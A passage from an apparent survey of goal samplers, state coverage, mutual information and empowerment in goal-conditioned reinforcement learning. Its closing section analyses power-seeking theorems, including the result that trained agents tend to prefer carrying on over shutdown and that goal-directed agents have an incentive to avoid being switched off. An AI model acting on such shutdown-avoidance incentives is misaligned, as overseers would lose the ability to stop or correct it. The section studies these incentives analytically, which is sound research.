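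The source of candidates matters because a sampler cannot favour a state that is missing from the buffer, whatever its exponent. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this limit by replacing a pool of visited states with a generator trained on the midpoints of past trajectories. The learner, the scoring rule, the number of candidates and the budget of 10 million steps stayed the same. Mean success over training rose in both mazes. The generator beat the pool in four of five paired seeds in a maze with two routes, and in all five in a maze with a rarely crossed gateway.

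Another variant moved each generated goal to the nearest state the agent had visited. This improved the mean in the two-route maze but removed the benefit at the gateway, where the nearest visited state could be on the wrong side of the passage. Restricting goals to visited states, a safeguard that MEGA relies on, can therefore limit MEGA where it needs to expand.

A sampler can also favour rare states in one step and familiar states in another. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* scores familiarity as N/(N + 1) after N visits, so one visit scores 0.5 and nine visits score 0.9. The method discards candidate subgoals whose familiarity is above a threshold. One term in its ranking then favours the more familiar of the remaining candidates, to avoid subgoals that the agent barely knows. A single α would describe neither the filter nor the ranking.

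### Samplers compared on the same learner

A sampler affects results only through the experience it produces. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) notes that the definition of a policy's value for any one goal does not include the distribution of goals. Researchers therefore have to vary the sampler and hold the learner fixed to find out whether samplers drive coverage. Pitis and colleagues did this for MEGA, and three later teams have run similar tests, though none of the three was neutral because each included its own sampler in the comparison.

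Castanet and colleagues entered Stein variational goal generation (SVGG), their sampler of mutually repelling goals, which aims for the distribution

p_goals(g) ∝ exp( f(D(g)) ) × V(g)

Here D(g) is a network's prediction of the agent's success, f is a curve that peaks at medium difficulty, and V(g) is high near states the agent has reached. Because nobody can compute the missing constant, SVGG represents the distribution by m = 100 candidate goals and repeatedly moves each candidate xᵢ by

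(ε/m) Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ∇ ln p_goals(xⱼ) + ∇ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]

where k is large for candidates that are close together, both gradients are taken with respect to xⱼ, and ε sets the step size. The first term pulls candidates towards useful difficulty, and the second is the repulsion.

SVGG did best overall in a comparison with MEGA, GoalGAN and random past goals on four point mazes, an ant maze and three robot-arm tasks, with four seeds each. GoalGAN was the weakest of the established methods. Every agent learned with DDPG and HER, and success was averaged over test goals spread over a grid of the valid area.

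GoalGAN and SVGG both target goals of intermediate difficulty, so this can't explain why GoalGAN came last and SVGG first. Castanet and colleagues blame GoalGAN's adversarial training, which is often unstable, and its tendency to generate invalid goals. Their ablation supports the need for both parts of SVGG's formula. A version that used only V, which spread goals over the reached area regardless of difficulty, did worse than the full method. That version resembles Skew-Fit at α = −1, which suggests that spreading practice evenly is not enough for the agent to learn full control.

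Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DISCOVER, a sampler with a target, with samplers that favour rare states to different degrees: an even sampler (α = −1), MEGA, HER, and the part of DISCOVER that ignores the target. All used the same off-policy learner. DISCOVER learned fastest in point mazes, ant mazes and a cube-moving task, at both difficulty levels of each. In higher-dimensional mazes, the samplers without a target did not reach even 10 percent success within 50 million steps, which shows that favouring rare states more strongly does little to make up for the lack of a target.

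Their theory gives a reason. The number of places to cover multiplies with each added dimension, whatever the agent's preference among them. For DISCOVER they prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes before the target comes within reach grows no faster than

D d² / κ³

where D is the distance to the target, d is the number of features that describe the value function, and κ is how far each success extends the agent's range. The size of the goal space does not appear. However, the proof assumes that values are linear in known features and that practising one goal gives usable information about its distance from the target, which neural networks need not satisfy.

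DISCOVER was only marginally faster in the ant maze when given the straight-line distance to the target in place of its own estimate. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also ran agents that had no intermediate goals and explored through curiosity or other reward bonuses. None of these agents solved even the simpler versions of the tasks, so choosing goals made a large difference with this kind of learner.

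Yang and colleagues measured coverage most directly. They divided each dimension of the goal space into 50 bins and recorded how many bins their agents visited and how evenly. In their grid worlds, every method eventually reached full coverage, so the methods differed only in how evenly they spread their visits, measured as entropy. Averaged over training and most tasks, entropy as a share of its maximum was 0.89 for their sampler, SUN. It was 0.85 for AdaGoal, which picks the goals on which several value functions disagree most, 0.83 for DISCOVER without its target, and 0.71 for random exploration.

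| Sampler | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| SUN | 86.0% |
| SUN, adding rarity to reachability instead of multiplying | 84.1% |
| SUN, keeping one goal for the whole episode | 82.5% |
| AdaGoal | 78.7% |
| DISCOVER without its target | 74.2% |
| Random exploration | 40.2% |

About half of SUN's lead over AdaGoal disappears when SUN is limited to one goal per episode. The rest presumably comes from how it scores goals. Scoring goals by rarity alone worked well in a car-driving task where the agent could reach every goal, but failed where some goals were out of reach. When Yang and colleagues added the rarity and reachability scores together, the rarity bonus shrank as visits accumulated, and reachability gradually dominated the total. A sampler like this favours rare states less strongly as training goes on, even with fixed settings.

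In these studies, goal choice affected coverage when the learner stayed the same. There is less support for the claim that a stronger preference for rare states is always better. MEGA did better than an even sampler in the long mazes used by Pitis and colleagues, but more recent gains come mostly from choosing goals based on reachability, difficulty or a target.

The learner also influences how much the sampler matters. Matthews and colleagues switched from sampling only goals the agent had already seen to sampling evenly from every goal in their Craftax environment, including impossible ones. After the switch, their agents, which learn about all goals from each step, increased their lead over the baselines. This suggests that poorly chosen goals can do less harm when an agent learns more from each episode.

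### Exploration with one hard goal

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) presents the strongest challenge to goal curricula. Its agent has no curriculum and, in every training episode, pursues the same difficult goal on which it will later be tested. In the five-region example, all practice would go to region 5, and the entropy would be zero throughout training.

The agent uses contrastive reinforcement learning, which needs no reward. One network turns a state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a vector ψ(g). For a stored step, training raises the product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) when g came later in the same trajectory and lowers it when g came from another trajectory. The product then indicates how likely the action is to lead to g, relative to how common g is. The policy learns to choose actions with a high product.

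The practice goal never changes, but the policy still trains on many goals drawn from experience. Training it on the hard goal alone made performance worse. As with HER, diverse training goals help even when the practice goals do not vary.

Liu and colleagues used three simulated robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze, with five seeds each. In each arm task, random actions produced no success in 600,000 episodes. The contrastive agent first succeeded after the following number of episodes, on average:

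| Task | Episodes before first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Navigate a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

Long before these successes, the arm learned to move its gripper, then to push the object, and later to pick it up. Liu and colleagues also counted the distinct positions the object had visited. The count rose until the agent began to reach the goal reliably, then levelled off. So the agent widened its coverage without a sampler that favoured rare states, and later explored less without a preset schedule.

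A version that practised a human-designed range of easy, medium and hard goals did considerably worse in all four tasks than the version that practised one hard goal. However, that range was fixed, and the comparison included neither MEGA nor Skew-Fit, so it shows only that one hard goal can beat a poor curriculum.

Single-goal exploration depended on the learning algorithm. A standard off-policy algorithm rarely succeeded, either with HER and the same single goal or with a reward for partial progress. When Liu and colleagues replaced the product of two vectors with one network that took the state, action and goal together, single-goal exploration no longer worked well. They did not explain how the vectors drove exploration.

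Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed one. If each vector φ(s, a) matches the average of the vectors for the states that follow, the policy in effect collects a hidden reward at every state s of

ψ(s)ᵀψ(g)

which is high when s resembles the goal in the learned representation. At first all states have similar vectors, so every place looks promising. Training has to tell visited states apart, and a component that they all share with the goal is no help in doing so. The vectors of visited states therefore lose that component, their hidden reward falls, and the agent moves on to places that still look like the goal. Once it finds the goal, training raises the reward along the successful route.

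In effect, the agent prefers unvisited places because of the learned reward, not the sampler. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this explanation with a version that stores one vector per state in a table instead of using a neural network. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, frequently visited states became less similar to the goal before the first successes and more similar afterwards. When they replaced the vectors with a separate number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. The compact vectors matter because they force states to share components.

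When a patch of a four-room maze was given the same vector as the goal, the agent detoured into the patch even on successful trips. When one room was given the opposite vector, the agent avoided it. These interventions are better evidence of cause than the correlations are.

In the same maze, replacing the single goal with evenly sampled goals prevented effective exploration. The even sampler did not lower the hidden reward in frequently visited places. Practice goals that would spread out many HER-based agents can thus interfere with this one. An even or rarity-seeking sampler that helps one learner may not help another.

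It is less clear how widely the mechanism applies. Liu and colleagues gave their agent an impossible goal in a maze, and it headed towards the goal, got stuck, and left a fair number of states unexplored. In the table-based version, Bastankhah and colleagues used a random vector as an imaginary goal, and the agent eventually explored all four rooms. But that version had access to the true effect of every action, which makes exploration easier. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* reports similar exploration by teams of agents, in tasks where alternative methods never succeeded.

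Longer tasks may still need intermediate targets. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained a contrastive agent to stack up to eight cubes without rewards, demonstrations or a goal curriculum. Established curiosity methods never succeeded at eight cubes in a billion steps. The agent computes a series of waypoints between its current state and the goal, and uses more of them for harder problems. Fixing the number of waypoints made performance substantially worse. These waypoints are also goals the agent sets itself, but they depend on the route to the final goal, not on how rare a state is.

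Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) drop goals entirely in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*. They reward an agent when its learned vectors fail to predict where it will go next. The reward favours varied futures among states the agent has already seen, and random static on a television did not distract the agent. The method covered more of ant and humanoid mazes than earlier exploration methods, and also explored well in robot-arm tasks and a version of Craftax. But its policy takes no goal as input, so a user cannot tell the agent which of the places it has visited to return to.

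## Checking when wide coverage amounts to control

An agent that explores widely but takes no goal as input has coverage without control. For this reason, Pong and colleagues rejected state entropy as a sole objective and chose the mutual information between the commanded goal G and the final state S, which requires both coverage and control.

### Varied goals and readable outcomes

Skew-Fit rests on this identity:

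I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

The goal sampler raises the first term. Training the policy to reach its goals lowers the second term, which is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the outcome is known.

Suppose an agent can end an episode in one of three places, A, B or C. The table compares four policies, with all entropies in nats. The user asks for each place equally often, except in the second row, where they ask only for A and B.

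| Policy | Outcome entropy | H(G) | H(G \| S) | Mutual information | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders at random | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 33% |
| Reaches A and B reliably | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Reaches all three reliably | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 100% |
| Goes to B for A, C for B and A for C | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 0% |

The wandering policy visits every place equally often, but its outcomes don't depend on the goal. The policy that is reliable on two goals has control but not full coverage, because it never goes to C. The last policy always goes to the wrong place, yet the mutual information between its goals and outcomes is as high as the perfect policy's. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove the general result that shuffling which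 goal leads to which outcome leaves the mutual information unchanged, even if every attempt now fails. Ordinary goal-reaching agents avoid this problem because their reward compares the outcome with their goal.

Mutual information can also correct for the high success rate that familiar goals produce. Suppose every failed attempt in the five-region example leaves the box in region 1. The mutual information is then 0.54 nats for evenly spread goals and 0.52 nats for goals drawn in RIG's proportions, although the agent reaches far more of RIG's goals.

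### Empowerment and the best mix of goals

Empowerment is a channel capacity. As *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains, a channel is a fixed set of probabilities for each output given each input. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can produce. In the original definition of empowerment, the inputs are actions and the outputs are later observations. Pitis and colleagues use goals as inputs and achieved goals as outputs:

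E = max over p(g) of I(G; S)

This channel includes the trained policy as well as the physics, so its capacity changes as the policy learns. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the action-based definition, under which empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, but not on the policy. The information that a particular policy achieves is then a lower bound on empowerment.

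*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves the maximum out of the definition and uses "empowerment" for the mutual information between goals and states. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) separate the two meanings into potential and effective empowerment. A hiker on a peak with many trails has high potential empowerment, while effective empowerment measures how much the hiker's behaviour varies with the chosen trail.

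The maximum matters because the even spread of goals that Skew-Fit aims for maximises only H(G). Suppose the agent always reaches A and B when asked, but when asked for C, it reaches C half the time and ends in A and B a quarter of the time each.

| Goals A / B / C | Outcomes A / B / C | H(G) | H(G \| S) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 42% / 42% / 17% | 1.099 | 0.417 | 0.682 |
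| 50% / 50% / 0% | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 44% / 44% / 12% | 47% / 47% / 6% | 0.974 | 0.220 | 0.754 |

Asking evenly for all three goals gives slightly less information than never asking for C. To find the best mix, let c be the share of requests that are for C, and split the rest equally between A and B. The mutual information is easiest to calculate as H(S) − H(S | G):

I = h(c/2) + (1 − c/2) ln 2 − 1.5 c ln 2

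Here h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The first two terms are the entropy of the outcomes, and the last is the uncertainty that requests for C introduce. The slope is zero when (1 − c/2)/(c/2) = 16, which gives c = 2/17. The agent's empowerment is therefore ln(17/8), or 0.754 nats, which it reaches by asking for C only 2 times in 17.

A result in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) can be used to check whether a mix of goals maximizes the information. At the maximum, the outcomes of every input in use must have the same KL divergence from the average outcomes. In the best mix, this divergence is 0.754 nats for all three goals. When the goals are requested equally often, it is 0.875 nats for A and B but only 0.294 for C, so shifting requests from C to A and B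 raises the information. A fourth goal whose attempts always ended in A or B at random would have a divergence of only 0.06 nats from the best mix's average outcomes, so the best mix would never include it.

Practising in these proportions would be a mistake because C is the only goal on which the agent can still improve. If the agent mastered C, choosing the three goals equally often would raise the mutual information to 1.10 nats. Equal choice gives more information than A and B alone once the success rate at C passes about 52 percent. If a user wants all three places equally often, leaving out C would also reduce the share of requests the agent fulfils from 83 to 67 percent. Empowerment measures the mutual information that the present policy gives under the most informative choice of commands.

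The example also violates the assumption in Skew-Fit's convergence proof that outcomes are at least as varied as goals. When goals are sampled uniformly, the outcomes have an entropy of 1.03 nats, compared with 1.10 for the goals.

Ji and colleagues show that methods that learn skills instead of goals can keep an even distribution and still reach the maximum, because a skill's code has no meaning before training. In the example, 34 equally likely codes would reach the maximum if 15 led the agent to pursue A, 15 to pursue B and 4 to pursue C. A goal-conditioned agent cannot reassign its commands this way, because each command refers to a fixed goal.

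### Letting practice gather the data

Pitis and colleagues distinguish two ways of increasing empowerment. Methods such as DISCERN and Skew-Fit do this on-policy by trying to make the practice goals diverse and have the agent reach them. Pitis and colleagues argue that an off-policy agent does not need to do this because it can relabel its experience. MEGA chooses practice goals purely for the data they produce, and relies on training with relabeled experience to make the outcome predictable from the goal.

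If C is the rarest place in the buffer, MEGA may set it as the goal in every episode. H(G) is then zero, and so is the mutual information between practice goals and outcomes. But 100 attempts end at C about 50 times and at A and B about 25 times each, and relabeling can use all 100 to train the policy for all three goals. Someone who measured on-policy information would conclude that the agent had no control, even if its performance on evenly spread test goals was improving.

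Pitis and colleagues express the link to empowerment as an approximation:

max over practice goals of [ H(achieved goals) − H(outcome | commanded goal) ] ≈ max over commanded goals of I(commanded goal; outcome)

They give two reasons why the sides are not equal. One is that the maximisations are over different things. MEGA chooses what to practise, whereas empowerment concerns what someone could command after training. The two entropies on the left can therefore come from different sets of goals, and their difference need not equal the mutual information for either set.

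The other reason is that MEGA uses the entropy of the whole history, not of what the current policy does. A buffer with equal numbers of visits to A, B and C has an entropy of 1.10 nats, whether or not the policy can still reach all three. If the policy now reaches C on only half of the attempts and otherwise ends in A or B equally often, the mutual information between the command and the state reached can't exceed 0.754 nats, whatever the mix of commands. If the policy has forgotten C and always ends in A or B instead, the limit is 0.693 nats.

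The argument also assumes that relabeled training makes outcomes reliable, but it did not always do so when Castanet and colleagues tested MEGA. MEGA's better results in long mazes support separating data collection from training, but they don't show that the entropy of the history is a good estimate of control. Pitis and colleagues leave open whether the same separation would help empowerment-maximising methods in general.

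### Goal-reaching as a guess about the goal

Lowering H(G | S) directly would require the true probability of each goal given an outcome, which is hard to compute. A standard solution is to substitute a guess, q(g | s). Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build on the resulting inequality:

I(S; G) ≥ E[ ln q(g | s) − ln p(g) ]

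The right-hand side gets closer to the mutual information as the guess improves. An agent can use the expression in brackets as a reward and learn to visit states that make its goals easy to guess.

Suppose that the goals are states and that q is a Gaussian centred on the state reached, with a fixed spread σ. Then ln q(g | s) is a constant minus ‖g − s‖²/(2σ²), so the agent gets more reward the closer it ends to its goal. Choi and colleagues conclude that ordinary goal-conditioned reinforcement learning already maximises a lower bound on mutual information, with q held fixed. They call the bound very loose, but fixing q keeps the reward stable during training. It also rules out the policy that goes to B when the goal is A, because the reward falls with distance from the goal. A q learned from data could adapt to the swapped outcomes and reward them fully.

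Choi and colleagues' framework covers a range of methods, which differ in how much of the guess they learn. It keeps the goal distribution p(g) fixed, so it doesn't determine which goals the agent should practise, and its "variational empowerment" leaves out the maximum over goals. Skew-Fit, by contrast, uses mutual information to determine what the goals should be.

Learning only the spread of the Gaussian can help. In one test, a simulated point moved in two dimensions while random forces disturbed its position in one of them. The learned spread was 0.37 in the calm dimension and 1.65 in the disturbed one, so errors that the agent could avoid counted for more. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent with a learned spread reached its target in the calm dimension sooner than an agent with a fixed spread. This partly addresses the problem of goals that include things the agent cannot control,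 such as television static, but the sampler could still choose those goals.

A neural network can guess the skill more flexibly, but early in training, when the policy's behaviour is almost random, it can learn to tell states apart by fitting chance patterns in the data. In a test with 20 skills, the network guessed the skill correctly more than 90 percent of the time, but the areas it assigned to each skill had jagged boundaries, which can make a poor reward. Forcing the network to vary smoothly gave cleaner areas and often improved performance on harder tasks.

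Choi and colleagues also extended hindsight relabeling to learned skills. Their method guesses the skill from the final state of an attempt, then relabels the attempt with that skill. They tested it with DIAYN, a method that learns a fixed number of distinct skills, on simulated walking robots. With 1,000 skills on a humanoid robot, relabeling raised the accuracy of the guesses from 10 to 76 percent.

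But the robot became worse at matching velocities that expert policies had produced. Choi and colleagues tested this by converting each target state to a skill, running the skill, and comparing the result with the target. The squared error rose from 0.33 to 1.57 with 1,000 skills and from 0.21 to 0.87 with 200, but it fell with 10 or 20. Results for two other robots were mixed. The learning curves average only three seeds, so individual figures are uncertain. Still, when the humanoid had many skills, its behaviour became much easier to tell apart while control over its velocity, which a user might want, got worse.

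### Distinct outcomes that lie close together

One reason is that mutual information does not depend on distance. Stretching the coordinates of half the table changes the differential entropy of the box's position but not its mutual information with the goal. This removes the problem of choosing coordinates, but it also means that large and small movements can score the same. If an arm has two commands, the mutual information is 0.69 nats whether they reliably move the box to opposite ends of the table or to two distinguishable spots a centimetre apart.

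Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that this is why skill-learning methods often settle on simple, static behaviours that cover few states. The objection is strongest when the designer fixes the number of skills. With K equally likely skills, the mutual information cannot exceed ln K, and any K distinguishable outcomes reach that limit. The objection applies less to Skew-Fit because its goals are states, so H(G) can grow as the agent discovers new ones.

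METRA replaces the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart outcomes are. It measures distance in steps. A network φ maps states to points so that neighbouring states are at most one unit apart, and each skill z is a direction on this map. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z

so the policy learns to travel as far as it can in each direction. In the experiments, this produced varied movement in simulated four-legged and humanoid robots that had only camera images as input, which no earlier unsupervised method had done.

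Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the explanation but not the results. They show that METRA's training of φ is approximately the same as maximising a lower bound on mutual information. But METRA's reward for the policy omits one part of that bound, which they call an anti-exploration term. They built a simpler method that also omits this term, and it performed about as well as METRA. When they restored the term, so that the policy maximised the full bound, their method failed to discover skills in a test of how much ground the ant covered. So even this defence of mutual information depends on changing the objective to get coverage.

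Ji and colleagues ask how well a set of skills prepares an agent for an unknown reward. They prove that in environments with finitely many states, if the rewards for different states are independent and random, the best available skill earns on average at least about half the mutual information in nats. But higher mutual information does not always mean better preparation. In their counterexample, a starting point with two reliable outcomes has higher mutual information than one with three unreliable outcomes, but the agent adapts less well from it. Similarly, dropping C slightly raised the three-goal agent's mutual information but left a third of an evenly spread set of requests unfulfilled.

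Even the guarantee fails in continuous spaces. An environment can allow any number of distinguishable skills whose outcomes all lie within a tiny region. The mutual information then grows without limit, but every skill earns almost the same reward if the reward function is smooth. The result also fails when the rewards concentrate on things the agent controls poorly.

Adding skills does not necessarily fill the gaps. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, barring geometric coincidences, maximising mutual information yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states, and sometimes only two in a three-state environment. The number of policies that are optimal for some reward can be exponentially larger. They also find that the average of the learned skills' state distributions is the best starting point for adapting to the least favourable reward. However, this result assumes an idealised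 form of adaptation that directly adjusts the distribution of visited states, which real learning algorithms cannot do.

### Matching the measure to the task

The identity doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* compares three tasks: being at the goal at a set time, reaching it at any point before a deadline, and spending as much time there as possible. These tasks can have different best policies. For example, an agent with a goal across a river might do better on one task by jumping, which is quick but rarely works, and on another by taking a slower route over a bridge.

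The right measure of information depends on the task. If each skill takes a different route to the same final state, an observer who sees the whole route can identify the skill, so the mutual information between skill and route is as high as possible. But the mutual information between skill and final state is zero, and a user cannot control where the agent ends up by choosing a skill.

Goal-reaching success gives a firmer guarantee. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who are interested in measuring how much power people keep when AI systems assist them, derive a lower bound on the mutual information from two quantities in an agent's logs. One is the rate x at which the agent reaches the commanded goal. The other is the rate c at which the outcome would match the goal if the two were unrelated. The mutual information is at least

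x ln(x/c) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − c))

When the three goals are requested equally often, the agent succeeds 83 percent of the time, against a chance rate of 33 percent. These rates guarantee at least 0.53 nats, and the true value is 0.682. The corresponding upper bound in the *Control-Maximization* paper is 0.87 nats, which holds if the agent is at least as likely to reach each goal when pursuing it as when pursuing any other. The wandering policy's success rate equals its chance rate, so its lower bound is zero however many places it visits.

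## Checking what the trained policy takes over from the sampler

A high success rate on a user's goals shows that the trained policy goes where the user asks, but it doesn't show what the policy does when a request is unclear, unfamiliar or already fulfilled. In those cases the policy might still head for places that the sampler favoured, which would mean that the policy itself seeks coverage, as the training process does.

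### When the sampler's weights cancel out

In the simplest case, nothing carries over. Suppose the agent receives its goal at the start of each episode, every goal gets some training, and the policy can represent the best response to each one. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ p(g) V(π, g)

where p(g) is the goal's share of the training goals and V(π, g) is the return the policy can expect when it pursues g. Because the policy takes g as an input, its behaviour for one goal places no limit on its behaviour for another. It can make every V as large as possible at once, and this maximises the sum whatever the weights are, as long as they are positive. A goal with 1 percent of the training has the same best response as it would with 90 percent. The agent simply pursues the goal it receives.

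*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on this separation. People help choose which states the agent revisits, but the policy learns from relabeled experience and never uses their judgements directly. Torne and colleagues argue that wrong feedback hampers exploration, but policy learning still converges to the optimal solution.

The argument is weaker for policies that learn by imitation, as theirs does. An imitating policy copies whichever actions led to a goal in the stored data, and those actions depend on which goal the agent was practising at the time. If the agent mostly reached a place while heading somewhere else, the policy may learn a roundabout route to it.

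Even for a policy that maximises reward, the weights can matter again for several reasons:

- Capacity and training time are limited. The network shares its parameters across goals, so an improvement on one goal can cost accuracy on another, and the goals with more weight win that trade.
- Some goals never occur in training. Their weight is zero, so the objective says nothing about them, and the network extrapolates from the goals it knows.
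- The goal input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. The policy then has to give one response to several possible goals, and the best single response depends on how common each of them was.
- The goal changes midway. If this happens in training, the agent does better by staying within reach of the likely next goals, and the sampler determines which goals are likely.
- Nobody resets the environment between attempts. If the learner counts rewards across attempts, it pays to finish near the goals that tend to come next. A learner whose value estimates stop at the end of each attempt has no such incentive, although the sampler still affects where its attempts begin.

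Designers sometimes want an agent to keep later goals within reach. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds a reward for remaining able to complete future tasks, which are drawn uniformly from all possible goal states. The reward discourages irreversible damage, such as breaking something that a later task might need.

### One door to three goals, another to one

We can use a small invented example to work out what an unreadable goal does. An agent stands in front of two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to goals A, B and C, and the right door leads to D. A policy that can read its goal takes the right door for D and the left door for the others, so it succeeds every time, whatever mix of goals it was trained on.

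If the policy can't read the goal until it has gone through a door, it has to choose the same door for every goal. Its success rate is then the total weight of the goals behind that door.

| Training goals A / B / C / D | Success through the left door | Success through the right door | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 75% | 25% | Left |
| 10% / 10% / 10% / 70% | 30% | 70% | Right |

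When practice is spread evenly across the goals, the policy appears to prefer keeping more of them reachable. When 70 percent of practice is on D, it gives up the other three goals to reach D. In both cases, it favors the option with the larger total share of practice, regardless of how many goals that option includes. This result is derived from the training objective, not from experiments.

The result for even practice also depends on what the policy knows and has time to do behind the door. If it never learns which goal it has but has time to visit all three places on the left, the table is still correct. If it has time to visit only one place, each door gives a 25 percent chance of success, so the preference disappears.

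A partly readable goal can have the same effect. Suppose the policy's reading of the goal points to the correct door with probability r. Under even practice, a reading that points right is correct with probability

0.25r / (0.25r + 0.75(1 − r))

This is above 50 percent only if r is above 75 percent. At r = 70 percent it is 44 percent, so the best policy takes the left door even when its reading points right. The more unevenly the weights are split between the doors, the more accurate the reading must be before the best policy follows a request for the lighter side.

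The learning method changes the size of the effect. A policy that imitates successful attempts and cannot distinguish goals would copy their proportions, going left 75 percent of the time under even practice. With HER at k = 4, four fifths of the goal labels lie behind whichever door the agent took. If the stored door choices didn't depend on the goal, a value function that cannot distinguish goals would then assign the doors 95 and 85 percent, instead of 75 and 25 percent without HER. The left door still has the higher value, but a smaller learning error could reverse the order.

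### Robots that cannot read their instructions

Vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements, offer a close parallel. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model without instructions and tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. In three of the four task sets, each scene goes with one task. On these sets, the model succeeded 90.2, 99.6 and 86.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.8, 98.8 and 92.0 percent for the ordinary model, which received instructions.

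In the remaining set, several tasks share the same scene, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. Success fell from 97.4 percent with instructions to 9.8 percent without them. The set has ten tasks, so a policy that always carried out the same one would score 10 percent. Lian and colleagues conclude that the policy is "dominated by the prior" it learned from the dataset's statistics. They did not change how often each task appeared, so the experiment doesn't test whether the policy's default follows those frequencies.

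A model that does receive instructions can still learn to ignore them. If v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction given the scene. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, that uncertainty is zero, and the model can't learn anything from the instruction about what to do. A sampler that nearly always sets the same goal from a given starting state creates the same problem.

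Zhou and colleagues derive a related limit for policies trained on relabeled goals. They compare a policy with the data's goal-agnostic behaviour, meaning how often each action occurs in a state regardless of the goal. For one common kind of policy update, the average squared distance between the two is at most

E[Δ²] / (8τ²) + I(A; G | S)

Here Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest action values, and a larger τ makes the policy follow those values less closely. The last term is how much information the relabeled goal gives about the action once the state is known. If the values barely differ and the goal gives little information, the policy has to stay close to the average behavior in the data. The practice goals helped produce that behavior, so a sampler could influence even a policy that hardly depends on its goal.

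Their experiments support the part about information. When they replaced some training goals with unrelated states from the dataset, every algorithm performed worse, and the policies' actions responded less to changes in the goal. However, they did not measure whether these less responsive policies acted to increase state coverage.

### What the power-seeking theorems say about a sampler

A separate body of theory asks whether agents with many different goals would all tend to keep their options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state s as

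POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

where γ is the discount factor, V\* is the best achievable value and R(s) is the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. The average runs over a distribution of reward functions. Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on what the outcomes are worth.

In the two-door case, suppose each goal is a place that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent reaches it one step after the door and stays there. The power behind each door then equals the total weight of its goals, which gives exactly the success rates in the table. Turner and colleagues point out that power is sensitive to the choice of distribution. If the distribution rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

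"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. To define "most", the paper takes a reward function or a distribution, considers every way of reassigning its rewards to states, and counts the assignments that favour each action. Suppose we reassign the weights 10, 10, 10 and 70 among the four goals, three of which are behind the left door. The left door wins in three of the four possible arrangements, because the 70 is behind it, but it loses in the one this sampler uses. The theorem is useful when we don't know which goals an agent will have, but for a known sampler we can add up the weights directly.

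A theorem about most goals also doesn't imply that an agent with a clear goal will pursue something else. If the user asks for D and the policy can read the request, the right door is optimal. The agent's goal may still give it reasons to keep some options open. For example, an agent on its way to A has an incentive to avoid being switched off before it arrives, but that incentive comes from the goal and would exist under any sampler.

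These proofs assume optimal policies and a finite set of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to a wider range of decision procedures, which need only be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing their parameters can redirect their choices. A policy is retargetable through its goal input if it uses that input; otherwise, only retraining can redirect it.

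In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal, then a new situation in which the agent can shut down or carry on. If shutting down is optimal under one of these reward functions, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit indefinitely makes carrying on optimal. The new reward function fits the training data equally well because neither state occurred in training. With n states that can be revisited indefinitely, carrying on is optimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions, which is 75 percent for n = 3 and 99 percent for n = 99.

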